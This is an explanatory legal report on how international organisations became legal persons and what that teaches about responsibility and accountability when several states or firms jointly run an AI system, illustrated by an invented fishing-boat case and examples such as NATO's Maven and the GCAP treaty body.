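# What International Organisations' Legal Personality Teaches About Governing Jointly Controlled AI Systems

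## What are legal personality, responsibility and a multi-party AI system?

International organisations, such as the United Nations (UN) and the World Health Organization (WHO), are bodies that states create to do common work and that act in their own name. A person harmed by such a body may therefore have to seek redress from the organisation rather than from its member governments, and lawyers have argued for decades about what should happen when the organisation cannot or will not pay. States and firms have also begun to run artificial intelligence (AI) systems jointly, which raises the similar question of who is responsible when a system that belongs to several parties harms someone. Few writers have compared the two subjects at length. The rules for organisations come from treaties, court opinions and expert commentaries, and applying them to AI is mostly a matter of inference.

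### Legal persons under national and international law

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties under a legal system. Human beings are natural persons. Companies are juridical persons, which means they have this capacity only because lawmakers gave it to them.

Suppose three friends each put 5,000 euros into a bakery company. The company, not the friends, signs the lease, owns the oven and owes money to the bank. If the bread poisons a customer and a court awards her 40,000 euros, the company owes her that sum. If it has only 15,000, she ordinarily cannot collect the rest from the friends, who lose only what they put in. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, listed the usual powers of a company: it can sue and be sued, make contracts, borrow, own property and be convicted of crimes. Lawmakers accept that some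 customers will not be paid in full, because limited risk encourages people to invest. As safeguards, a company must carry a label such as "Ltd" in its name, and courts occasionally "pierce the corporate veil" and hold the owners liable if they have abused the corporate form.

A state either recognises a legal person or it does not, as Chesterman put it, but the rights and duties that come with recognition vary widely. Ecuador gave its ecosystem rights but no duties. A legal person with only duties would be of little use to a victim, because it could not own property and so could not pay any damages a court awarded. A person that can own property but has very little is not much better for the victim.

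Personality also belongs to a particular legal system. The bakery company exists because one state's law provides for companies. International law, which governs states' dealings with one another, has its own persons, and until the early twentieth century most lawyers thought only states qualified. An organisation such as the WHO is a person under both national and international law. Under Swiss law it can rent offices in Geneva much as a company would. Under international law it can make treaties, which the bakery cannot do. One is its 1951 agreement with Egypt, which the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, interpreted in an advisory opinion in 1980.

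An organisation acquires legal personality under national law and under international law by different routes. Article 104 of the UN Charter requires member states to give the UN the legal capacity it needs on their territory, which is a matter of national law. Italy's Court of Cassation said in 1999, in a dispute between the European University Institute and a man named Piette, that a treaty clause of this type gives an organisation personality only under the national law of the states that signed. Beneyto (2013) observed in *Accountability of international organisations for human rights violations*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, that states hardly ever explicitly grant personality under international law; lawyers instead trace it to the International Court of Justice's 1949 opinion in *Reparation for Injuries*, which inferred the UN's personality from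 its functions.

### What counts as an international organisation

The working definition comes from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law. Its *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001, the 2001 Articles) sets out when a state is responsible for breaking international law. Its *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011, the 2011 Articles) does the same for international organisations. Neither text is a treaty. Courts frequently cite the 2001 Articles, and many governments regard them as largely a statement of existing customary law. States still disagreed in late 2025 about whether to turn them into a convention, according to the UN Sixth Committee's summary of their debate, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*. The 2011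 Articles carry less weight. The Commission acknowledged that it had little practice to draw on, and its guide, *Responsibility of international organizations*, shows that the General Assembly has only taken note of them, five times between 2011 and 2023.

Article 2 of the 2011 Articles defines an international organisation as a body established by a treaty or another instrument of international law, with its own international legal personality. The Commission explained that this personality is distinct from that of the members. In other words, the organisation can act for itself. States must be among the members. The WHO, whose constitution is a treaty, qualifies. So does the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which the Commission gave as an example of a body that states founded without a treaty.

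Whether a body meets the definition depends more on its founding instrument than on its membership. Twenty states set up the Institut du Monde Arabe in Paris, but they did it as a foundation under French law, so it falls outside the definition. The World Conservation Union also falls outside, although more than 70 states were members when the Commission wrote. Having non-state members does not disqualify a body. The World Tourism Organization admits non-governmental bodies as affiliates, and the Commission saw mixed membership as a growing trend. So three states could found a body by treaty, admit a private firm as a member and still have an international organisation. The Commission cautioned that it wrote the definition for the purposes of the 2011 Articles, and that a body that fails to meet it may still come under some of the same principles.

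### Responsibility, liability and accountability

These three words mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English, but lawyers distinguish them because one can apply to an organisation when the others do not.

The Commission used the same two-part test of responsibility for states and organisations. An act or a failure to act is internationally wrongful if international law attributes it to the state or organisation, meaning that it counts as that party's own act, and if it breaches an international obligation that binds that party. Harm alone does not make conduct wrongful. The Centre for International Law's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011), an unofficial edition of the text, sets out the consequences. A responsible organisation must stop the wrongful act if it is still going on and make full reparation. This means restoring the earlier situation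 where possible, compensating for the remaining loss, including lost profits, and giving satisfaction, such as a formal apology, for whatever money cannot repair.

The Commission wrote only secondary rules in the 2011 Articles. These determine when an organisation has breached an obligation and what follows from the breach. The obligations themselves come from primary rules, such as a treaty's ban on polluting a river. Anyone who wants to hold an organisation responsible therefore has to find a primary rule outside the Articles and show that it bound the organisation at the time.

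This report uses "liability" to mean a duty to pay. It arises most often in national law, as when an organisation's driver dents a parked car and the owner claims the cost of repair. Beneyto noted that in international law the word refers to a duty that arises whether or not the conduct was lawful. The Commission left this kind of liability out of both sets of Articles.

Suppose, for example, that an organisation runs a dam on a border river, and no rule forbids it. If the dam bursts despite every precaution, the organisation has breached nothing and bears no responsibility, though a treaty might still oblige it to pay for the flooded fields. If it had skipped safety measures that a treaty required, it would also be responsible, because it would have broken a duty to prevent harm. The Commission reasoned this way about lawful activities in general.

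*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars had disputed whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens kept them, arguing that the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from volunteering information, but he interpreted this requirement broadly enough to include an ombudsman who exposes a failure and leaves parliament to act on it. An operator that published every log of its AI system would be transparent, but it would not be accountable in Bovens's sense if nobody could question it about the logs.

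It also matters who an organisation must account to. Beneyto pointed out that organisations have traditionally answered to their member states, but his own concern was the individual with a complaint. An organisation can pass every audit its members order and still owe no explanation to a person its staff have injured. It can even owe that person money while its immunity from national courts keeps her from suing for it.

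An accountability gap exists when harm has occurred and no one can be held responsible or made to pay compensation for it. The term does not cover claims that are merely slow or expensive, or cases in which the victim recovers from a party that was only partly to blame. It reflects two separate worries. Beneyto described a fear that states will hand delicate tasks to an organisation and then "hide" behind its separate personality. For AI, writers point to systems that act fast, without step-by-step direction and in ways that outsiders find hard to reconstruct, so that no person or company seems to have made the decision. Chesterman thought that people often overstate these AI gaps, because existing law already makes someone responsible in many cases. It is harder to tell whether he is right when several states and firms share one system, because his main comparison was with the ordinary company,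 which is subject to one body of national law and to courts that can hear claims against it.

### Three forms of multi-party AI system

In this report, a multi-party AI system is one that several states or firms own, supply, direct or operate together, so that no one of them controls all of it. The law has no settled name for such systems. They can take at least three forms, which differ in whether a joint legal person exists and, if so, which legal system created it.

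States can conclude a treaty that creates an international organisation to run the system. The organisation holds the servers, signs the supply contracts and issues the system's outputs in its own name. That name may be little guide to who does the work, because member states may lend the operators and a private firm may build and update the model.

In the second form the parties use national law. They may found a company, take shares in it and have it run the system, as the twenty states did with their French foundation in Paris, though for a very different purpose. Or they may sign a contract that divides up the tasks, with one party supplying the data, another the model and another the staff. The choice greatly affects outsiders, because a company is a new legal person with its own bank account, while a contract creates no new person and leaves an outsider who wants to complain to work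 out which party did what.

The third form has no joint operator. Each party owns its own AI agent, an AI system that takes actions such as using software or issuing orders with little step-by-step human direction. The agents exchange messages, respond to one another and together produce results that none of the owners planned. High-frequency trading is a simple precursor. As Chesterman noted, its algorithms make agreements with other algorithms on behalf of their owners, and no one runs the whole. "System" is a loose word for such a collection, since no one owns it as a whole.

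The word "agent" can mislead here, because international lawyers used it long before AI developers did. Under the 2011 Articles, an agent of an organisation is an official, or another person or entity, whom the organisation has charged with carrying out or helping to carry out one of its functions. The Commission took the idea from the 1949 opinion, which broadly described an agent as any person through whom the organisation acts. The Commission made explicit that entities count as well as people, but it was not thinking of software. Whether an AI agent, which is a kind of technology, can ever fill this legal role is part of the problem of attribution.

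### The fishing boat

An invented case makes the forms easier to compare. States A, B and C and a private firm, F, operate a surveillance system that looks for smugglers at sea. The system wrongly identifies a fishing boat as a smuggler and orders a patrol from B to seize it. The patrol seizes the boat, and the crew spends nine days in detention and loses 1,000,000 euros.

Officers from A staff the control room. F updated the model a week before the seizure. C has only voted for the budget.

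The case has three versions:

- In version 1, a treaty body runs the system. It has 200,000 euros.
- In version 2, a company under A's law runs the system.
- In version 3, there is no joint body. The parties have separate AI agents, and the harm to the crew arises from the way those agents interact.

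## How did international organisations become legal persons, and with what limits?

In version 1 of the fishing-boat case, the crew must deal with a treaty body because that body counts as a legal person separate from A, B and C. Lawyers now take this status for granted, but it was unsettled until an opinion in 1949. That opinion concerned the reverse situation, in which an organisation had been harmed and wanted to claim against a state.

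### Joint bodies before 1945

Governments have founded joint bodies since the early nineteenth century, when they set up commissions to manage shared rivers. They rarely gave these bodies any status in international law. Klabbers (2025), in *The Vacuum Assumption in International Organizations Law*, traced this to an expectation that an organisation would deal only with its own members. The Rhine Commission's founders planned for its commissioners, one per state, to meet in Mainz every 1 November. The telegraph union, founded in 1865, gained a small office three years later to collect statistics and publish rates. Nobody expected either body to make treaties with outsiders or bring claims against them, so the founders wrote no clause allowing it. Even the League of Nations had no such clause.

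Italy's Court of Cassation did recognise a kind of personality in 1931. Mr Profili had sued the International Institute of Agriculture in Rome for compensation after it dismissed him. Two lower courts agreed to hear the case because the Institute was not a state and so, in their view, not a subject of international law. The Court of Cassation overruled them, reasoning that the Institute was free from interference by any one member state and had to settle its own staff disputes. Profili could then complain only to the employer that had dismissed him. Klabbers noted that personality in this case meant independence from the members, whereas lawyers today use the word for the ability to act internationally. The case is still an early example of an organisation's separate status depriving an individual of a remedy, and it helped to prompt the creation of special tribunals for international staff.

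In 1945, the drafters of the UN Charter left open whether the UN was a legal person in international law and whether it could bring a claim against a government. Article 104 deals only with national law.

### The killing of Count Bernadotte

On 17 September 1948, members of Lehi, a militant Zionist group, shot dead Count Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem. Bernadotte, a Swede, was the UN's mediator in Palestine. Colonel André Sérot, a French UN observer, died in the same attack. Israel controlled that part of the city and had not yet joined the UN.

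That December the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, a formal answer to a legal question that does not bind states as a judgment would. It asked whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for an injury to a UN agent, first for the UN's own losses and separately for those of the victim or his family. If the UN could claim for the victim, the Assembly also asked how that would fit with the right of the victim's own country to claim for him.

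The judges answered on 11 April 1949 in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations*, and most discussions of international organisations' legal personality still begin with that opinion.

The judges started with what it means to bring an international claim. A state with a grievance can protest, ask for an enquiry, negotiate, or go to a tribunal if the other side consents. To find out whether the UN could do the same, they asked whether it had international personality, by which they meant the ability to hold its members to their obligations to it.

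The text of the Charter gave no answer, so the judges reasoned from the UN's tasks and from what it was already doing. The UN had its own organs and concluded agreements with its members, who had to assist it and carry out the Security Council's decisions. The judges pointed in particular to the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which creates rights and duties between the UN and each state that signs. They found it hard to see how such a convention could operate unless the UN was a legal person. Klabbers has called this example inaccurate because the UN is not itself a party to the convention. The judges concluded that the UN could not do what its founders intended without legal personality, and that its members must therefore have given it the necessary competence.

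The International Court of Justice found that the UN was a legal person but not a state, still less "a super-State". The UN could hold international rights and duties and bring claims to protect its rights.

Legal personality did not settle which rights the UN had. A state has every right and duty that international law recognises, but an organisation's rights depend on its purposes and functions, as stated or implied in its founding documents and developed in practice. The judges reasoned that the UN could hardly function if every claim needed joint action by "fifty-eight or more Foreign Offices", so its members had given it the capacity to bring claims when its work required them.

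All fifteen judges agreed that the UN could claim for its own losses, such as any compensation it had paid to an agent's family or the cost of replacing someone who had died on a distant mission.

The UN's right to claim for the victim's own losses was harder to establish, because under the traditional rule of diplomatic protection only the injured person's own state may claim on his behalf. The judges relied on what lawyers now call implied powers, rejecting the argument that UN staff owe the organisation a loyalty resembling citizenship. Under this doctrine, an organisation has the powers its founding treaty grants and any others essential to its duties. The UN sends people into dangerous places, and their own governments may have no legal ground for a claim or no wish to make one. An agent who depended on his government for protection might also feel obliged to please it, and a stateless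 agent would have no government to turn to. The judges concluded, by eleven votes to four, that the UN had to be able to protect its agents itself and could therefore include the victim's losses in its own claim.

Israel was not yet a UN member, so the Court also had to decide whether any of this applied to a state that had never signed the Charter. In one sentence, and without citing precedent, it held that the fifty founding states could create a body with objective personality because they made up "the vast majority" of the international community. Other states had to accept that personality whether or not they recognised the body.

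The judges voted 10 to 5 on the Assembly's remaining question, which was how to reconcile the UN's claim with one by the victim's country. Neither has priority, and the defendant state cannot be made to pay twice for the same damage. The UN can avoid most conflicts by claiming only for breaches of duties owed to itself, and it can settle the rest by agreement. It may even claim against the victim's own state, because its right to claim comes from the victim's work for the UN, not his nationality.

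### The dissenters

Green Hackworth, the American judge, agreed that the UN could claim for its own losses, but he based this on the Charter's clauses on legal capacity and privileges. He described the UN as an organisation of "delegated and enumerated powers". He thought judges could imply a further power only if the UN needed it to use one that the members had expressly granted, and he saw no such need for claims on behalf of victims. The UN could compensate a victim's family under a contract or a settled policy and then recover the money as its own loss. If the members wanted it to do more, they could sign a treaty. He also thought the majority had underrated the staff's loyalty. The civil aviation, monetary and health organisations had nearly identical clauses on staff independence, and he doubted that these gave all of them a right to bring diplomatic claims.

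Badawi Pasha, the Egyptian judge, objected that international law has no common rules for all international persons. In his view, each depends on its own constitution and exists only for the benefit of the states that accepted it. Sergei Krylov, the Soviet judge, thought the majority had invented a rule. He conceded that outsiders could not ignore the UN as an "objective fact", but argued that only a special agreement could place them under a legal obligation to it. Even so, both men voted to let the UN claim compensation from a non-member for its own losses. The judges disagreed mostly about claims for harm to the UN's agents, and objective personality met less resistance in the voting than Krylov's language suggests.

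Alejandro Alvarez voted with the majority but conceded much of Krylov's point. He wrote that the Court had "proclaimed a new precept of international law", and that whether one called this developing the law or creating it was only a matter of words. This kind of reasoning had older models. *The Jural Personality of the United Nations*, an editorial comment from 1949, cited *McCulloch v. Maryland*, the 1819 case in which the US Supreme Court inferred that Congress could found a bank although the Constitution mentions no such power. The comment also quoted Hersch Lauterpacht, who had observed in 1934 that the Court's predecessor interpreted the powers of international bodies liberally while paying polite respect to state sovereignty.

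### What Israel paid

The Secretary-General submitted the claim for Bernadotte in April 1950, after Israel had joined the UN. In his reply, published by the United Nations as *Letter Dated 14 June 1950 from the Minister for Foreign Affairs* (1950), the Israeli foreign minister denied that his government had failed in a duty to provide an armed escort. He accepted a list of police failures, including not cordoning off the scene at once and not holding an identification parade. Israel enclosed 54,628 US dollars for the UN's monetary loss but did not accept all of the UN's legal arguments. The Secretary-General considered this substantial compliance. Countess Bernadotte had decided not to claim, so the payment did not test whether the UN could claim for harm to the victim or his family, the question on which the judges had split 11 to 4.

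The money for Colonel Sérot came closer to doing so. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's report *Israel Pays Reparations to U.N. in Death of French Observer*, Israel paid 25,233 dollars to cover what the UN had given Sérot's widow and spent on his funeral. Hackworth would have accepted that as the UN's own loss. Israel also paid 575 dollars that Sérot's father had sought and the UN had claimed on his behalf. The dissenters thought the UN had no right to make such a claim.

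The UN has continued to use its right to bring claims, with mixed success. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Israel's Settlement of UN Claim Involving Gaza* (2010) recorded that Israel paid 10.5 million dollars in January 2010 for losses the UN had suffered in the Gaza conflict a year earlier. But when the General Assembly asked for 2.4 million dollars over Israel's 1996 shelling of a UN compound in southern Lebanon, an Israeli official called the request "ridiculous", JTA reported. The UN has few ways to press such a claim, because only states can be parties to cases at the International Court of Justice, and other tribunals can hear the claim only if the state agrees.

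### Where personality comes from

In 1949, the judges referred both to what the UN's founders intended and to what the UN did. Later writers have disagreed about which of these gives an organisation legal personality.

Most lawyers say an international organisation's legal personality comes from its founders' will, either stated in the treaty or implied by the international tasks they give the organisation. Klabbers found the popularity of this view odd, since founders so rarely wrote down any such intention. For example, the Maastricht Treaty created the European Union in the 1990s without a clause on personality, and many lawyers argued that the Union therefore had none, although it was supposed to conduct a foreign policy. Clauses granting personality have since become more common. But treaties ordinarily bind only the states that join them, so the founders' will is a weak explanation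 of why other states should accept an organisation's personality.

Finn Seyersted, a Norwegian lawyer, argued in the 1960s that legal personality follows from facts. On his view, a body with its own organs that no single state commands is an international person, whether or not its founders considered the question. He held that non-members must accept its personality for the same reason they must accept a new state. The Italian judges in the Profili case had reasoned similarly, but only about the Institute's internal affairs.

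Klabbers proposed a compromise in a 1998 essay on the European Union, *Presumptive Personality*. If an organisation does things that only an international person can do, such as concluding treaties, others should presume that it is one until somebody proves otherwise. Klabbers thus treats the 1949 opinion as a rule about the burden of proof. In practice, this lets a court deal with an organisation whose founders left no record of their intentions.

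Chasapis Tassinis (2025), in *Common Assumptions about the State When Theorizing International Organizations*, argued that no rule was ever needed to make organisations legal persons. These writers look for one because they treat the state as the natural person of international law and the organisation as an artificial one, like a company, but he argued that states are artificial too. In a companion chapter, *Institutional Genealogy as the Foundation for Theorizing International Organizations*, he traced states to the capacity of a national community to describe its own institutions, and argued that international law is open to other institutions with the same origin. An organisation would then be a person by default, even in relation to non-members.

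*Freeing International Organisations from the Shadow of State-Centred Legal Theory* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), a review of his book, objected that if communities create legal persons by describing themselves, it is hard to see why large companies, indigenous peoples and networks of experts should not qualify. The reviewer also thought the theory offered little help in distinguishing organisations from public-private partnerships and looser forms of cooperation. This is a serious weakness for jointly run AI systems, because firms are likely to be among the partners.

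International organisations also differ from companies in that no register confers legal personality on them. Anyone who doubts that the bakery company exists can look it up in a register, but doubts about a particular international organisation may last until a court or another government has reason to take a position.

### Can three states create one?

A, B and C cannot claim to represent the vast majority of the international community. The Court did not explain how many states would be enough, or whether the number mattered. On a narrow reading, the opinion covers only the UN and perhaps a few other near-universal bodies.

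A small membership has not been much of an obstacle to legal personality. The Benelux Union has three member states. Four states, Egypt, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, founded the Arab Organization for Industrialization in 1975 to manufacture arms. After the venture broke down, the British firm Westland Helicopters tried to hold Egypt to an arbitration clause in its contract with the organisation. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court refused. It said, in a passage that a United Nations rapporteur later quoted, that the members' dominant role "cannot undermine the independence and personality of the Organization", even though a committee of their ministers was its highest authority.

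An organisation can have just two founders. The UN and the government of Sierra Leone created the Special Court for Sierra Leone, a war crimes court, by treaty. Lawyers for one defendant, Augustine Gbao, argued that the Security Council had unlawfully handed its responsibilities to a new organisation with a separate legal personality. The judges dismissed the motion in 2004.

The Board of Peace, which President Trump chairs, raised the question again. In November 2025 the Security Council welcomed the Board as a transitional administration for Gaza "with international legal personality". In January 2026 its founding states signed a charter in Davos that also claims this personality for the Board, but describes a mission not confined to Gaza. The charter needs the consent of only three states to enter into force. France and several other governments declined to join. The Council's resolution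 gives the Board a better claim to recognition than three states alone could, but it is doubtful whether that support extends to work outside Gaza.

In its commentary on the 2011 Articles, the International Law Commission read the 1949 opinion as favouring objective personality in general. On that reading, there is no need to ask whether an injured state has recognised an organisation before deciding whether the organisation is responsible. The Commission added that an organisation existing only on paper could not have objective personality.

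Both remarks matter in version 1. Suppose the fishing boat flies the flag of state D, which never joined the treaty. If D accepts that the body is a separate person, it will normally claim against the body, which has 200,000 euros. If D refuses to recognise the body, it can argue that A, B and C acted together and that each owes the crew compensation. D might therefore do better by refusing. The facts would give its argument some support, since A's officers staff the control room, B's patrol made the seizure and F maintains the model. This is an inference from the Commission's remark about paper organisations, and no court has said how much a body must do for itself before it counts as real.

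### Duties and powers

A legal person can owe duties as well as hold rights. The Court developed this point in its 1980 opinion on the WHO and Egypt. Some members wanted to move the WHO's regional office out of Alexandria after Egypt made peace with Israel, and members disagreed about whether the WHO had to give two years' notice under its 1951 agreement with Egypt. The judges said that organisations are subjects of international law and must comply with its general rules as well as with their own constitutions and treaties. The WHO therefore had to consult Egypt in good faith and give reasonable notice before moving the office.

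Klabbers thought the Court had found a workable settlement without a principle behind it, because the Court struggled with Egypt being both a member of the WHO and an outside party to a contract-like agreement with it. The judges also did not list the general rules that bind organisations. Most of these rules grew out of the practice of states, and the Völkerrechtsblog reviewer asked why organisations should be bound by customs that others had settled without them. The crew would face this problem because human rights treaties that prohibit arbitrary detention may bind A, B and C, but the joint body has probably signed none of them. The crew's lawyers would therefore have to show that a general rule applies to it.

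An organisation has narrower powers than a state, which lawyers call the principle of speciality. In 1993 the WHO's members asked the Court whether using nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. In 1996 the Court refused, by 11 votes to 3, to answer. The WHO could study how nuclear weapons harm people and prepare to treat the victims, but the Court reasoned that it did not need to know whether their use was lawful to do this work, because the health effects would be the same either way. The Court also declined to find that the WHO had an implied power to raise the question. On the same day, it answered a similar question from the General Assembly, whose remit covers peace and security.

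Implied powers and speciality therefore set the limits together. Both depend on the organisation's purposes, and so depend heavily on how broadly the founders describe them. If the treaty between A, B and C says that the body exists to detect smuggling, a power to store ship movements is easy to imply, but a power to detect illegal fishing is not, even though F might be able to add that function in one software update. Software can change what a body does much faster than diplomats can amend its treaty. No court has yet dealt with an organisation that exceeded its powers through a software change.

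Lawyers call an act beyond an organisation's powers *ultra vires*. The doctrine is less strict than it sounds. In a 1962 opinion on the costs of peacekeeping, the Court presumed that an act was within the UN's powers if it was appropriate for one of the UN's stated purposes. Usually no outside court can hear a challenge to that presumption, and Klabbers described the doctrine as not very useful for controlling organisations. An organisation that exceeds its powers may still be responsible for what it did, because under the Commission's rules the conduct can still count as its own.

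The French lawyer Alain Pellet drew a wider conclusion from the 1949 opinion. He argued that because organisations are not states, the rules on their responsibility should differ considerably from those for states, yet the Commission's two sets of articles differ on only a few points.

### The Frankenstein problem

Founding states have their own reasons to worry about creating a separate legal person. Guzman's *International Organizations and the Frankenstein Problem* (2013) compares states to the scientist in Mary Shelley's novel, who gives his creature life and then loses control of it. He argued that states keep their organisations weak to avoid this. States let them gather information, host negotiations and make recommendations, but seldom let them make rules that bind a member against its will. He thought states had been too cautious and had given up useful cooperation by limiting their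 organisations in this way.

Members can keep control by voting against a proposal, objecting that it is *ultra vires*, withholding money or leaving. The United States gave the WHO notice of withdrawal in January 2025 and left a year later. Klabbers pointed out that members need not follow any principle when they use these methods, and that outsiders cannot use them.

Other writers doubt that such controls work as well as states suppose. Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, argued that organisations acquire authority because they are bureaucracies with rules and expertise. Officials who decide who counts as a refugee, for example, have power over people's lives and need no new treaty to exercise it. Staff may also follow their own routines so closely that they defeat the organisation's purpose. *Toward an Identity Theory of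 International Organizations* similarly criticises the conventional picture in international relations for reducing organisations to passive machinery for states.

Klabbers observed that members sit in an organisation's assembly and usually on its executive board, but have much less influence over the secretariat, where permanent officials do the daily work. When an organisation lacks the power to make a treaty, its officials often sign a memorandum of understanding instead, on the theory that it is not legally binding and so needs no legal basis. Many of these arrangements are harmless, such as an agreement to run a joint seminar. Private donors also have influence. The Gates Foundation, for example, is among the WHO's most generous contributors, although it is not a member.

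So Guzman and his critics may both be right about the same organisation. States can deny a body formal powers and a decent budget while its staff, or a contractor, still decide most of what it does. In Version 1, A, B and C control the votes and the money, but F's engineers changed the model a week before the seizure, and C could not have learned what the change did by voting on the budget. The members' caution also harms people outside the organisation. If A, B and C keep the body poor so that it stays obedient, it will have only 200,000 euros when the crew claims 1,000,000.

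## Which AI systems do several states or firms already run together?

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) comes closest to version 1 of the fishing-boat case, in which a treaty body runs a system that a private firm supplies. It has bought an AI command system and owns a small fleet of surveillance drones. Elsewhere, states and firms share technology through joint companies and contracts, or let their separate AI agents interact in the same marketplace.

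### Systems that treaty bodies run

NATO's drones are five RQ-4D Phoenix aircraft based at Sigonella in Sicily. According to NATO, fifteen member states, including Germany, Italy, Poland and the United States, bought them through a joint agency, which gave the main contract to the American company Northrop Grumman in 2012. The fifteen finished handing the system over to all NATO members and the alliance's procurement agency in March 2022, so more states now use the aircraft than chose the supplier.

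Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe, NATO's operational headquarters, and the alliance's air command jointly assign the missions. Pilots fly the drones by remote control, so the drones are not AI agents. Analysts at Sigonella combine the drones' radar data with data from member states and send the results to commanders and governments. The force works on border control and maritime security, among other tasks. A mistaken report about a fishing boat could therefore involve one member's data, another member's analyst and an aircraft that belongs to neither.

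The command system is Maven Smart System NATO, from the American software company Palantir. The NATO Communications and Information Agency completed the purchase in March 2025, six months after NATO set out what it needed. According to the agency's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the software uses large language models (AI models trained on huge amounts of text) and other machine learning. Staff use it to combine intelligence, identify targets and plan operations. SHAPE intends to add new AI models over time.

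In *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), a NATO training centre credited Palantir with developing, delivering and implementing the software. NATO officers still give the orders. Vice Admiral Morley told the defence publisher Janes that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us", and urged care over the data going in and coming out.

NATO's commanders can stop using Maven if they lose confidence in it. Palantir's contract determines what the company may change or withdraw, and NATO did not disclose even the price, as Breaking Defense reported in *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). Adamowski (2026) reports in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland signed its own contract for Maven in November 2026. A faulty update could then affect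 both NATO and one of its members, although each deals with Palantir separately.

NATO's members settled its legal status in the 1951 Ottawa Agreement, long before they bought Maven or the drones. The agreement gives NATO legal personality and protects it from legal process unless it waives that protection. Anyone harmed through Maven or the drones would start from these rules, which were not written with such systems in mind.

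In December 2023 Britain, Italy and Japan signed the *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme*, which sets new rules for developing a fighter aircraft together. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published the text. The Convention creates the GCAP International Government Organisation (GIGO), whose listed tasks are managing the programme and placing contracts, not flying aircraft. The Convention does not mention AI, but GIGO is still a useful model for version 1 because it has three founding states and private suppliers, and because the Convention deals directly with personality, liability and claims.

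Article 3 gives GIGO both international legal personality and full legal personality within its members' jurisdictions. The drafters of the UN Charter had provided only for the domestic kind. A steering committee with equal numbers of representatives from the three states has overall control. An agency does the daily work under a chief executive elected by the committee. Government officials from the three countries fill most of the agency's posts, but their governments must not try to influence them. A state can leave, normally after twelve months' notice, but dissolving GIGO takes a unanimous decision.

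Under Article 54, international liability for GIGO's activities falls "entirely on the GIGO itself" and on none of the three states. If one of them nevertheless has to compensate an outsider because GIGO's staff or committee members were negligent, GIGO must reimburse it. But GIGO's money comes mainly from the same three governments. If Italy paid a victim 900,000 euros and the three states contributed equally to GIGO's reimbursement, each would end up bearing 300,000. The clause therefore partly serves to share the cost among the members. It is an agreement between them, and whether an outsider has to accept it is a separate legal question.

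GIGO is usually immune from claims, with a few exceptions, including one for some transport accidents. Where immunity applies and GIGO does not waive it, Article 60 requires the steering committee to deal with the claim and settle it if it is justified. The Convention sets no deadline and provides no outside tribunal. If A, B and C had copied these terms, the fishing crew would have to ask representatives of A, B and C to decide whether their own organisation owed anything. The members could get answers more easily, since their national auditors may examine the agency's documents and report to their parliaments.

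### Joint companies, contracts and proposals

GIGO relies on companies to build the aircraft. In July 2026 the three countries placed a £4.6 billion development contract (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures 'major step forward' for GCAP fighter jet*). The industrial partner is Edgewing, a joint venture between Britain's BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and the Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement Company. Edgewing hired a consortium of electronics firms for eighteen months to develop the aircraft's sensing and communications, according to a company announcement (WebWire, 2026, *GCAP Electronics Evolution receives contract to deliver sensing and communications capability*).

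The project combines two of the forms that are separate in the fishing-boat case. A treaty body is at the top, a joint company is below it, and a consortium is below the company. If a sensing fault injured someone, the claimant might have to work through all three layers.

Firms can also cooperate without founding a new organisation. In 2025 thirteen banks joined a trial run by Swift, the international payments network, to improve fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer records. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. If such a system wrongly blocked a payment, the customer would presumably complain to her own bank, even if the pattern that caused the block came from another bank's data.

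Some proposals would go further and put the developer of an advanced AI model under joint ownership. The usual precedents are CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964. CERN's members are states, while Intelsat let governments name telecommunications companies to invest in it and help run it, which would suit a project that needs a firm's money and engineers. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, so even a treaty does not guarantee that a joint operator will keep its legal form.

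In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization as a way for governments to cooperate on AI development and governance. China did not present it as the operator of a shared model, so the organization's legal personality would matter less to someone harmed by an AI system than that of a body such as GIGO.

### Agents that belong to different owners

Version 3, in which separate agents cause harm together, is still mostly a forecast outside automated markets. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected agents across their own business functions. In their examples of agents dealing with other firms, the agents usually dealt with a person. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, but people respond for the suppliers. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates for clients such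 as DHL, and for now mostly people represent the carriers.

Online markets have gone further, with each competitor's program using the others' output as its input. Retailers use software from vendors such as Revionics to change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. In South Australia, Tesla's Autobidder bids in the electricity market on behalf of a large battery. These programs are not necessarily built on language models. They have no joint owner, and the competitors often have no contract with each other. Only the marketplace can pause all the programs, though each competitor can switch off its own.

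Such systems can cause losses without anyone ordering them. Reid and colleagues cited research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in areas with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms could not communicate with one another, and a driver who overpaid would struggle to identify anyone who had agreed to raise the price.

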